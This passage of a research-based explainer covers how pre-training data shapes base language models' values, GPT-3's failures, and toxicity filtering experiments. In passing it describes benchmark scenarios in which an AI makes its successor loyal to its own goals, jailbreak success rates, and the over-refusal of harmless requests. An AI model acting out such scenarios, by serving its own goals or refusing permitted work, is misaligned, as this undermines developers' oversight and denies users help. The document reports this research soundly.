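# Pre-training data and the values of base language models, and why fine-tuning and RLHF came to be needed

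## What does it mean for a base model to have values?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on networks of this kind. The longest and most expensive part of their training produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet an assistant. Its behavior depends largely on the text its developers chose to train it on. Researchers have argued over how far the choice of training text can make a model honest, fair or safe since at least 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a base model could write fluently and still produce abusive text.

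### Learning to predict text

In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the developer runs documents through the network and checks, at each position, how much probability it gave to the token that really came next. The loss adds up the misses:

L = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

The training loss is a sum over every token in the training text. A token that the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss (in natural logarithms), and one that it gave 1% adds 4.6. An optimiser repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the total over the whole corpus. The loss reaches its minimum when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the text. The formula has no term for truth or kindness. A token in a slur counts as much as a token in a recipe, and a model that gave low probability to abuse where abuse was likely would have a higher loss.

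Much of the text comes from the web. The non-profit Common Crawl regularly publishes a fresh sample, and its August 2026 release holds 2.14 billion pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the whole archive has more than 300 billion pages and probably over 100 trillion tokens, and its most frequent domains include Blogspot, Wikipedia, eBay and the fan-site host Fandom. The archive lacks pages behind a login, which include a lot of social media. Developers generally use a filtered version because the raw archive is full of duplicates, stray code, pornography and hate forums.

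Filters leave some harmful text in the training data. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) sampled 3 million pages and found that 4.1% of those from Common Crawl were toxic, compared with 2.11% from C4 and 3.9% from FineWeb, two public corpora that other teams had made by cleaning Common Crawl. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a different classifier on part of Dolma 3, a newer open corpus, and found that harmful documents made up 5.5% of the tokens. The results are not directly comparable, because one study counted pages and the other counted tokens, and they defined harm differently, but both found a few per cent. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, a few per cent is hundreds of billions of tokens.

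### From base model to assistant

The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the later stages in detail. The team pre-trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Midtraining used the same next-token objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material and produced the finished base model. Post-training changed the objective. The team first used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the outcome and training makes successful behaviour more likely. It finished with supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Other developers often start with supervised fine-tuning and follow it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the score is an estimate of what people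 would prefer.

The boundary between base models and assistants is less sharp than it was in 2020. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 pre-training data are synthetic, and the midtraining data include transcripts of AI agents in the chat format the finished assistant uses. A base model from 2026 may therefore have been trained on a good deal of assistant text, while GPT-3 was trained on almost none.

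A base model treats a request as text to continue. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe giving Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat. Claude Opus 4.6 is a finished assistant, but outside the chat format its output resembles a base model's. It continued the line as part of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for programmers, and filled in the file's metadata rather than writing a poem. To get rough assistance from a base model, developers have to arrange the text so that a helpful answer is the most likely continuation. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

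### Many writers in one model

The web has a great many authors, and they disagree about nearly everything. To predict the next word of a page, it helps to work out from the words so far what kind of person wrote it. A mixture formula expresses this:

p(y|x) = Σ_k p(k|x) p(y|x,k)

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible continuation, and k is a kind of writer. The term p(k|x) is the probability, given the prompt, that its writer is of kind k, and p(y|x,k) is the probability that such a writer would continue the prompt with y.

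A toy model mixes two kinds of writer. Careful writers have a weight of 0.8 and insult somebody in 1% of their continuations, while abusive writers have a weight of 0.2 and do so in 50%. The model then produces an insult with probability 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.108. If a hostile prompt shifts the weights to 0.3 for careful writers and 0.7 for abusive ones, the probability rises to 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.353. The prompt makes insults more than three times as frequent without changing any of the model's parameters.

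By Bayes' rule, the probability p(k|x) that a prompt x came from a writer of kind k is proportional to p(x|k) p(k), where p(k) is the prior weight of that kind of writer and p(x|k) is the chance that such a writer would produce the prompt. The odds of an abusive writer rose from 1:4 to 7:3, so the prompt must be about nine times as likely on an abusive writer's page as on a careful writer's. A single sneering sentence could plausibly shift the odds this much. A base model's insult rate is therefore defined only for a specified set of prompts.

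The formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any model and any way of sorting writers. The empirical claim is that trained networks contain something that works like k, and that a prompt can change it. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, applies the idea to writing style and cites a result that, under certain technical conditions, a long enough prompt can bring out any one style in the mixture. *PICLe* (Choi and Li, 2024) tested something similar with 99 personas, each defined by statements that such a character would or would not make. GPT-J, an older base model with six billion parameters, failed to give yes-or-no answers when asked directly. With three well-chosen examples in the prompt, it gave the persona's answer 67% of the time, a modest improvement on the 50% expected from guessing. With the same method, Vicuna, a model with supervised fine-tuning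 but no RLHF, went from 50.1% to 78.6%.

### Personas

Researchers in this field have used the word "persona" loosely. Minder and colleagues define it in terms of the process that generates text, as the set of traits, values and stylistic habits that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who is formal at work and crude among friends can still have one persona, as long as the persona and the situation together predict their behavior.

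Marks and colleagues base their account of AI assistants on this idea, which they credit to earlier writers. They argue that during pre-training a model learns to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text, much as a novelist can write many characters. Their formal statement in *The persona selection model* is close to the mixture formula. Pre-training yields a distribution over personas, including rival hypotheses about whether "the Assistant" in a dialogue is, for example, helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then acts as evidence, shifting weight toward the hypotheses that predicted it. The result is still a distribution, so context can still shift it. They leave open whether personas explain everything an assistant does, and they allow that post-training can add new abilities.

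If this is right, values belong to the personas, and the base model holds only the weights. One of the essay's experiments fits that reading. The prompt describes a coin flip that will decide which of two tasks an assistant must do, and the model has to predict how the coin lands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose one of the tasks and avoid the other. Marks and colleagues built 50 versions from five tasks of each kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 put much more probability on the result that led to its preferred task; in one version it gave "heads" 88% and "tails" 1%. Its base model typically stayed near 50% for both. This shows that the finished assistant's preferences had not yet spread into text outside the assistant's own lines. It does not rule out preferences elsewhere in the base model, because a model that simply predicts fair coins would give the same result.

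Other evidence also suggests that assistant-like characters exist before post-training. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and others, who found a direction in the internal activity of post-trained models that tracks how assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this starting point the alignment prior. It is the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours from which a base model draws when a prompt tells it to act as a particular persona. In the notation above, it is how the probability divides between aligned and misaligned y when the part of x that sets the persona is fixed, for instance as "You are an AI assistant". The same base model will have a different prior for a film villain. The alignment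 prior is usually the most defensible thing researchers can mean by a base model's values.

### Measuring values in a model that may not answer

Toxicity classifiers require the least from a base model. Researchers give the model opening lines, let it continue, and have a second model score the result for abuse. The score reflects wording better than intent, so polite advice on defrauding a pensioner may receive a low toxicity score. The score also depends heavily on the opening lines, as the toy example shows.

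Forced choices between actions come closer to testing how a model behaves. Tice and colleagues used a language model to help write 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' official specification or to the AI's own goals. But a base model may not choose between the options based on what they say. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put opinion-survey questions to three base models, and each model picked the first answer listed on at least 94.9% of the questions. They rightly dropped these results from their analysis of values.

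Tice and colleagues guarded against this by adding a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to midtraining, so that their models would be familiar with the format, and by averaging over eight versions of each prompt with the options in both orders. Averaging removes the bias but leaves the noise, and a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50% misaligned. Their baseline model's score of 45% on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of its leanings on its own. Comparing models trained on different text is more informative. The scenarios are also single questions with no tools or consequences, a limit that Tice and colleagues acknowledge.

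A base model can also have learned more about morality than its answers show. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) asked base models to judge everyday moral claims as true or false. Llama-3.1-8B did barely better than chance. The researchers then used an algorithm that learns without human labels. It searches for labels that do not contradict each other and that the base model can easily predict from one another. Accuracy rose to at least 81% for all four models tested. So the models had picked up a good deal about what people consider wrong, but direct questions failed to bring it out. However, the benchmark records crowdworkers' opinions, and a model can predict those opinions without acting on them.

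Another approach is to examine the probabilities a model gives to words instead of the answers it produces. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) ranked 82 nouns by the log-probability that each model gave them after prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words of agency (success, skill) ranked higher in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B than in Gemma 2 2B, while words of communion (love, friendship) ranked higher in Gemma. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing ever", which suggests that the measure reflects more than word frequency.

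Log-probabilities have a trap of their own, because differences between them can be enormous for words that neither model would ever produce. Say one model gives a junk token a probability of one in a trillion and another gives it one in a billion. The log difference is 6.9. A word that goes from 20% to 40% has a difference of only 0.69, though it matters far more. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the difference by the average of the two probabilities, p and q:

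½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The common word now scores about 0.21 and the junk token almost zero. The measure still compares single words and doesn't directly measure decisions.

Attack success rates measure how often a model fulfils harmful requests, which researchers often disguise. On most of their benchmarks, Minder and colleagues sampled five responses and counted an attack as successful if any one of them complied. Under that rule, a model that complies one time in ten would fail about 41% of the time, if the samples are independent. Minder and colleagues ran these tests after post-training, and the rate is hard to interpret for a raw base model. It may continue a request for a poison recipe with a recipe, or with three more forum posts asking for the same thing, which looks safe even though it isn't a refusal. A model that refuses everything also gets a perfect score, so Minder and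 colleagues measured how often their models refused harmless requests too.

### Harmlessness, truthfulness, instruction-following and values

These measures track different properties, and treating them as one causes much confusion. Suppose someone types, "How do I get my father to sign his house over to me?" A base model might continue with another question from the same forum thread, which would be a failure of instruction-following. It might repeat a myth about inheritance tax because the myth is common on the web, and that would be a failure of truthfulness. It might write a script for frightening the father, which would be a failure of harmlessness, a property that covers only abusive or dangerous text. An answer could avoid all three failures and still ignore the father's wishes.

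That last fault concerns values in the wider sense of what a model prioritizes when good things conflict. Minder and colleagues measured these values with dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or stay silent so that patients keep the drug. They used each model's choices across many such dilemmas to rank sixteen values. In their main experiment, they added short moral reflections to the training text of models with three billion parameters. Models that received the reflections only in midtraining became harder to jailbreak (trick into giving harmful answers), but learning and creativity still ranked highest, as they did in models trained without the reflections. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest in models that received the reflections throughout pre-training.

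## Where did GPT-3 and its contemporaries fall short?

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters and no supervised fine-tuning or RLHF, so its users worked directly with a base model. In tests from 2020 to 2022, GPT-3 and its contemporaries ignored instructions, repeated common falsehoods, and produced abuse or stereotypes. Developers have since replaced these models, but their failures help explain why later developers put so much work into training data and fine-tuning.

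### How OpenAI chose the text

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, list five sources for GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens:

| Source | Share of training | Tokens available | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
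| Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

WebText2 held under 4% of the available tokens but supplied 22% of the training text, because Brown and colleagues sampled more often from sources they considered better. It was an enlarged version of WebText, the corpus used to train GPT-2. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), a page qualified for the original WebText if it was linked from a Reddit post with at least three karma, a score based on users' votes.

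Common Crawl needed more work. Brown and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from raw Common Crawl. It gave each page a score s between 0 and 1, and they kept the page if a random draw from a Pareto distribution exceeded 1 − s. With their settings, the chance of keeping a page works out at:

P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−9)

The filter always kept a page that scored 1. The chance of being kept fell to 42% for a page that scored 0.9, 2.6% for one that scored 0.5, and 0.2% for one that scored 0. Brown and colleagues let a few low-scoring pages through to include some writing unlike their reference texts. Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

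This procedure selected pages that resembled well-regarded text. It had no label for cruelty, prejudice or falsehood, and Brown and colleagues judged it by whether it lowered the loss on a range of other texts. A fluent racist essay would probably have scored higher than a kind but badly spelled forum post. DeepMind's Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from 2021, had a filter for sexually explicit pages, but its developers also chose data for performance, setting the proportions of books, news and web pages to maximise scores on later tasks, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021).

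Even some of the well-regarded text was rated toxic. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran WebText through Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They counted a document as toxic if it scored at least 0.5, and 4.3% of WebText documents did. The figure for OpenWebText, a public replica, was 2.1%, even though OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive Reddit communities and the replica's makers apparently had not.

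Gehman and colleagues traced the replica's origins using the address it records for each page. Users had shared at least 212,000 of its roughly 8 million documents in communities that Reddit had banned or quarantined. By matching the replica against WebText, GPT-2's training text, they also found that WebText included at least 4,000 documents posted to r/WhiteRights, a banned community. GPT-3's filter used WebText as a model of good writing. The toxicity rates are rough because Perspective API overestimates the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or uses African American English.

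### Ignoring the instruction

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) states that GPT-3 learned to predict internet text rather than to safely do what a user wants. Its example is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 replied, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old," and then produced similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction, because on a web page the request could easily come from a list of exercises, where another exercise would follow.

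GPT-3 often had the knowledge a task required. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, it answered 14.4% correctly without examples and 41.5% when Brown and colleagues put sample questions and answers in the prompt. On TriviaQA the gain was smaller, from 64.3% to 71.2%. The examples made clearer what sort of document GPT-3 was continuing and what a good answer looked like.

Users seem to have adapted to GPT-3's limitations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so when OpenAI began to train models to follow instructions, hired labellers had to write the first ones. The paper also reports that GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time in tasks such as summarising, where everything in the output should come from the text supplied.

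### Repeating common falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. Human judges therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative. A human participant gave 94% true answers. The best model result was 58%, from GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. With the standard prompt, the share of true answers fell as the model grew:

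| GPT-3 version (parameters) | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version's answer was only "You smash a mirror," while the largest version's answer was seven years of bad luck.

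The last column complicates the result's reputation as evidence that larger models are less truthful. Answers that were both true and informative became slightly more common between the smallest version and the largest. True but uninformative answers fell from 22.8% to 2.2%, while informative false answers rose from 58.5% to 79.4%. This is still worse for users, because a specific wrong answer can mislead them in a way that an irrelevant remark cannot. The 58% record also includes many true but uninformative answers, since only 21% of the answers were both true and informative.

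Evasive answers can't fully explain why larger models were less truthful. Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, which scores the probability a model gives to true and false answers, so the model can't give an irrelevant one. Larger models did worse on this version too. In GPT-Neo/J, an open family modelled on GPT-3, the six-billion-parameter model was 12% less truthful than the 125-million-parameter one.

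Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has high likelihood under the training text. A model that predicts that text better should therefore produce more of them. To choose 437 of their test questions, they discarded candidates that the largest version of GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. This exaggerated the decline in truthfulness as models grew, but truthfulness also declined on the other 380 questions, which were not filtered this way. On those, the average truth score fell from 0.378 for the smallest version to 0.258 at 6.7 billion parameters, then recovered slightly to 0.284 at 175 billion.

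Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to make an ordinary trivia question with the same form. Larger models did better on these versions, so odd phrasing probably did not cause most of the original errors. Imitation is the better explanation, though a few questions may exploit other weaknesses.

### Abuse and stereotypes

Brown and colleagues tested their own model, GPT-3, for gender stereotypes. They gave it openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of male and female words. Male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations. The average log ratio of female to male was −1.11, which makes male words about three times as likely if the logarithm is natural. Adding "competent" to each opening, as in "The competent detective was a", lowered the average to −2.14, which would make male words more than eight times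 as likely. With "incompetent" it was −1.15, almost the same as with no adjective.

Brown and colleagues also generated 800 continuations for each of a series of prompts about gender, race and religion, and counted the words in them. After prompts such as "She was very", "beautiful" appeared 158 times, compared with about 24 times for the average descriptive word. Words associated with "Black" had the lowest sentiment score in five of the seven models they compared. "Violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. They concluded that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases", but presented the work as preliminary. The prompts mentioned race explicitly, and word counts are a crude measure because even a passage condemning slavery contains many negative words.

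Gehman and colleagues studied abuse on a larger scale. They took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, spread evenly over four bands of toxicity, and cut each in half. Each model they tested then continued every first half 25 times, for up to 20 tokens. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic openings and 50% of the innocuous ones. The other models did so for 44% to 60% of the innocuous openings.

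The 50% figure is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, so the risk from a single attempt is much lower. If every opening carried the same risk, a toxicity rate of 2.7% per continuation would produce that figure. The openings were also unusual, because half of the full sentences were chosen to be toxic. Only about 22,000 of the openings were themselves toxic, so at least a third of the innocuous ones must come from sentences that turned toxic later. A model that continued those with abuse may have been predicting the original text quite well. Still, an autocomplete tool with a failure rate of 2.7% would show toxic text to a lot of people. Even with no opening, each of the five models Gehman and colleagues tested could be expected to produce something toxic within 100 attempts.

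A short prompt could also undo attempts at steering. The model CTRL lets users choose a kind of text with a control token. With the Wikipedia token and no other prompt, it was significantly less toxic than the other models. When it was also given innocuous openings from OpenWebText to continue, it produced something toxic for 44% of them, compared with 50% when it used the token for general web text. The Wikipedia token selects one domain within a model that also learned from others, although Gehman and colleagues describe this version as trained only on Wikipedia. In terms of the mixture formula, the token gave more weight to encyclopedia writers, and a dozen words of web text largely cancelled that effect. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on another large model, used the same test and found that the toxicity of the continuations closely followed that of the prompt.

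### The data or the prediction task?

Even if every page in its training corpus had been accurate and polite, GPT-3 would still have answered the moon-landing request with more exercises, because accurate, polite websites also publish lists of exercises. The failure to follow instructions is therefore mainly a result of the prediction task. The content of the data matters more narrowly, in that a corpus full of instructions followed by good answers would make an answer the more likely continuation.

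A model learns to repeat a falsehood, such as the myth about mirrors, only when it is common in the training text and the objective rewards repeating it where people would. The same is true of abuse. Training on a corpus without such falsehoods would remove most imitative falsehoods, but not errors from poor learning. For example, when asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152,643, and it is unlikely that it copied this from the web. Gehman and colleagues found some direct evidence that abuse depends on the content of the training data. GPT-1, which was trained on a corpus of books with a high level of toxicity, produced toxic text without a prompt in fewer attempts than the other models. But the models differed in much besides their data, so removing harmful text and retraining the same model is a better test.

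Brown and colleagues had already criticised the pre-training objective in 2020, partly because it weights every token equally. They expected that scaling up prediction alone would eventually reach a limit. They suggested, among other remedies, learning the objective from humans.

Increasing model size affected these failures differently. Larger models more often gave informative but false answers. Toxicity hardly changed with size. The smallest version of GPT-2, with roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, produced toxic text for 48% of innocuous openings, compared with 50% for GPT-3. Some measures of stereotyping improved. Differences in sentiment between racial groups narrowed marginally, and GPT-3 was the most accurate of its family at working out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about occupations. It was also the only version that was more accurate for women than for men when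 the pronoun referred to the person doing the job.

Larger models performed better when given only an instruction, and often improved even more when the prompt included worked examples. But despite its size, GPT-3 did not follow instructions reliably, and OpenAI's labellers preferred the outputs of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3.

### Newer base models

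Instruction-following is the hardest of the three to compare over time because recent training data contains chat transcripts, which may make a sensible explanation the most likely continuation of a request to explain the moon landing.

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) collected scores for 63 base models from 16 families and compared TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common falsehoods, with HellaSwag, which tests whether they choose sensible endings to passages. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell as models grew to a certain size, then rose. That size ranged from 120 million parameters in the OPT family to seven billion in Falcon. OLMo scored 31.1% on TruthfulQA with both one billion and seven billion parameters, although its HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points. Phi and Qwen3 showed no decline in TruthfulQA scores at any size tested.

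The individual turning points deserve little weight. Amin puts the Pythia family's at about 3.5 billion parameters, yet reports an almost perfect negative correlation between the two tests across all eight Pythia models, which go up to 12 billion. The results for Phi and Qwen3 are more interesting because both families were trained on more carefully curated data. Amin attributes the improvement largely to that curation, but acknowledges that comparing Qwen generations can't separate its effect from that of other changes in training. The test questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on some of them.

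Very small models still struggle with TruthfulQA. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 22.4%, where guessing would give about 26%. Accuracy rose with size in every family tested, but the models' stated confidence hardly changed, with a median of at least 80% at every size. Because these models had to put their confidence into words, the results are better evidence about small models in general than about base models.

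Toxicity scores from different years are hard to compare. *TriEval* (2026) notes that RealToxicityPrompts relies on Perspective API, which can change between versions, so the same text may score differently today than in 2020. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found relatively low toxicity in most of the models it covered, but low scores in finished assistants reveal little about their base models. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) tested both base models and assistants. Every model was highly likely to answer toxic prompts with toxic text, while harmless prompts generally led to harmless text. The fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct produced fewer toxic outputs than its base version.

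## Does filtering the training text make a base model less harmful?

Controlled experiments show that deleting abusive pages before training makes a base model produce toxic continuations less often, but also makes it worse at recognising abuse and at predicting text by and about minorities. Filtering has worked better for keeping specific knowledge out of a model, such as facts that would help somebody build a weapon.

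### How filters choose what to delete

The simplest filter is a blocklist. The C4 corpus was built from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, leaving out every page that contained any word on a list of obscenities and slurs. The list was first used to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "sex" and "porn". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what this removed. Filtering with the list cut the number of pages by under 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but the number of tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The discarded pages must therefore have been, on average, more than three times as long as those kept. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so the rule filters by length as well as content.

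Dodge and colleagues took a sample of 100,000 pages that a blocklist had discarded and sorted them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. A blocklist also misses hateful text that uses none of the listed words.

Some developers filter pages by web address instead of by wording. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR, a corpus whose makers identified adult pages with a list of about 3.7 million entries that schools often use to control internet access. This method doesn't flag a health page just for mentioning sex, but it does flag harmless posts on a listed social network.

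A toxicity classifier scores the whole text of a page, and the developer discards every page that scores above a chosen threshold. Perspective API, which Gehman and colleagues used to measure toxicity, was trained on online comments that people had rated for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. Because the score is a probability rather than a measure of severity, a filter can discard a mildly rude page and keep a vicious one that avoids obvious insults.

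Quality classifiers, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, favour pages that resemble Wikipedia and books. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) shows that their scores are a poor guide to harmlessness. In the Pile, a public corpus of 22 sources, books scored well on quality but had the most profane, toxic and sexual content. Biomedical papers, academic writing and code scored low on quality. A strict quality filter could therefore keep a violent novel and remove a chemistry paper.

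### Less toxic output

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on three filtered versions of it. They removed pages with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, then ran Gehman and colleagues' test, which counts how often at least one of 25 continuations is toxic:

| Highest score allowed | Pages kept | Innocuous openings | Toxic openings |
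|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Stricter filters reduced toxicity, but even the strictest left plenty of it. C4 had little toxic text to begin with. Only 0.6% of its documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's training text. Yet GPT-2 did barely worse than the model trained on all of C4, scoring 48% and 88% on the same test. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a small amount of toxic text is enough for a model to continue a prompt with abuse.

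The strictest filter raised the model's loss to roughly that of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size. Loss rose by 34% on the documents most likely to be toxic, as intended, but also by 7% on the least toxic ones. Filtering the model's output worked better on the toxicity test. Welbl and colleagues let the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier rated as safe. This cut the toxicity rate for innocuous openings from 44% to 5% without retraining. However, anyone with a copy of the model can switch such a filter off.

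Human raters agreed that data filtering made the models less toxic, but after strong filtering, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be false alarms. Among the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The 17% in the table is therefore probably too high.

Longpre and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments, training 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They used a version of C4 without the blocklist so they could compare the blocklist with the classifier, Perspective API. The blocklist removed 21% of the data and reduced their overall measure of toxic output by 26%. The classifier, with a threshold of 0.7, removed 14% of the data and reduced toxic output by 24%. At the strictest threshold, 0.3, the share of innocuous prompts that led to toxic output fell from 41.8% to 19.8% on C4. The same threshold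 helped less on the Pile, where the share fell from 44.4% to 31.4%, although the filter removed about 40% of each corpus.

Quality filtering can make a model more toxic. When Longpre and colleagues removed the 16% of C4 that scored worst on quality, toxic output rose by about 10%. GPT-3's quality filter may have had a similar effect. The explanation is unclear, because removing the best-scoring pages also raised toxic output by about 10%. Books seem to be part of the explanation, since removing them from the Pile reduced toxic output by 6%, while removing Wikipedia raised it by 4%. Longpre and colleagues could not afford to repeat their training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

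### Text by and about minorities

Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model of dialect to estimate whose writing C4's blocklist removed. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. The dialect model was trained on tweets and may misclassify web pages, so these rates are rough, but the gap is large. Only 0.07% of the remaining pages were classed as African American English.

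The blocklist was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a sample checked by hand, 22% of the documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were non-offensive or non-sexual. Most of these pages were the kind the blocklist was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of subjects such as same-sex marriage.

Classifiers can make similar mistakes because of their labeled training examples. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two causes. Raters unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse. Also, a lot of abuse targets minorities, so words such as "Muslim" appear in many examples that raters correctly label toxic. A classifier can then learn to treat the dialect or the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

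Xu and colleagues tested the consequences by detoxifying GPT-2 after pre-training. One method, which used a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it generated text, multiplied perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. This does not directly test filtered training data, but the labels would cause the same problem in any filter that used them.

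Welbl and colleagues trained models from scratch on filtered text and found that filtering made predictions worse for some groups than for others. Their unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for women. Text about Hispanic Americans had a lower loss than text about European Americans before filtering, and filtering raised it more than for any other ethnic group tested. The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English, and filtering widened the gap. A higher loss makes it more likely that a finished assistant would serve these groups worse, though it doesn't show this directly.

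### Producing abuse and recognising it

Filtering out abusive text may also make a model worse at detecting it. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models to detect toxic text and scored them on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The strictest filter on C4 lowered the average score over four tests from 88.9 to 84.3. Most of the drop came from two test sets of hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers. On the other two, the drop was under two points.

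Longpre and colleagues also tried removing the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores. The resulting model was better at detecting toxicity, with an average score of 90.1, but its overall toxic output rose by 16%. It also answered questions unrelated to toxicity slightly better than the unfiltered model, while the strictest toxicity filter lowered performance on those questions by 2.7%. Part of that loss may be due to the smaller corpus.

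Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers prioritise recognising toxicity during pre-training, since they can curb toxic output afterwards. Meta made a similar choice with its open Llama 2 models. Its report, *Llama 2* (2023), explains that light filtering may help models with tasks such as hate speech detection and is less likely to accidentally remove some demographic groups from the data. The report acknowledges that the base models were no less toxic than their competitors, probably because of the light filtering. It also states that models trained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer examples in safety training.

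### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic training text makes a model easier to detoxify later. Their reasoning starts from the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations. If there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and changing one concept will disturb others. Li and colleagues call this entanglement and define it for concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

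Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Each v is a vector of length one, so the measure runs from 0 (perpendicular to every other concept) to 1 (on the same line as another). A model that has seen little toxic text might represent toxicity along a direction it also uses for an unrelated ability. Suppressing toxicity would then damage that ability.

They first trained a toy network to represent twelve artificial features in four dimensions. Twelve directions can't all be perpendicular in four dimensions, and even with the best arrangement, the largest overlap is √(8/44), or about 0.43. In the trained network, common features had an entanglement of around 0.8. A rare feature started higher and fell towards that level as the researchers added more examples of it.

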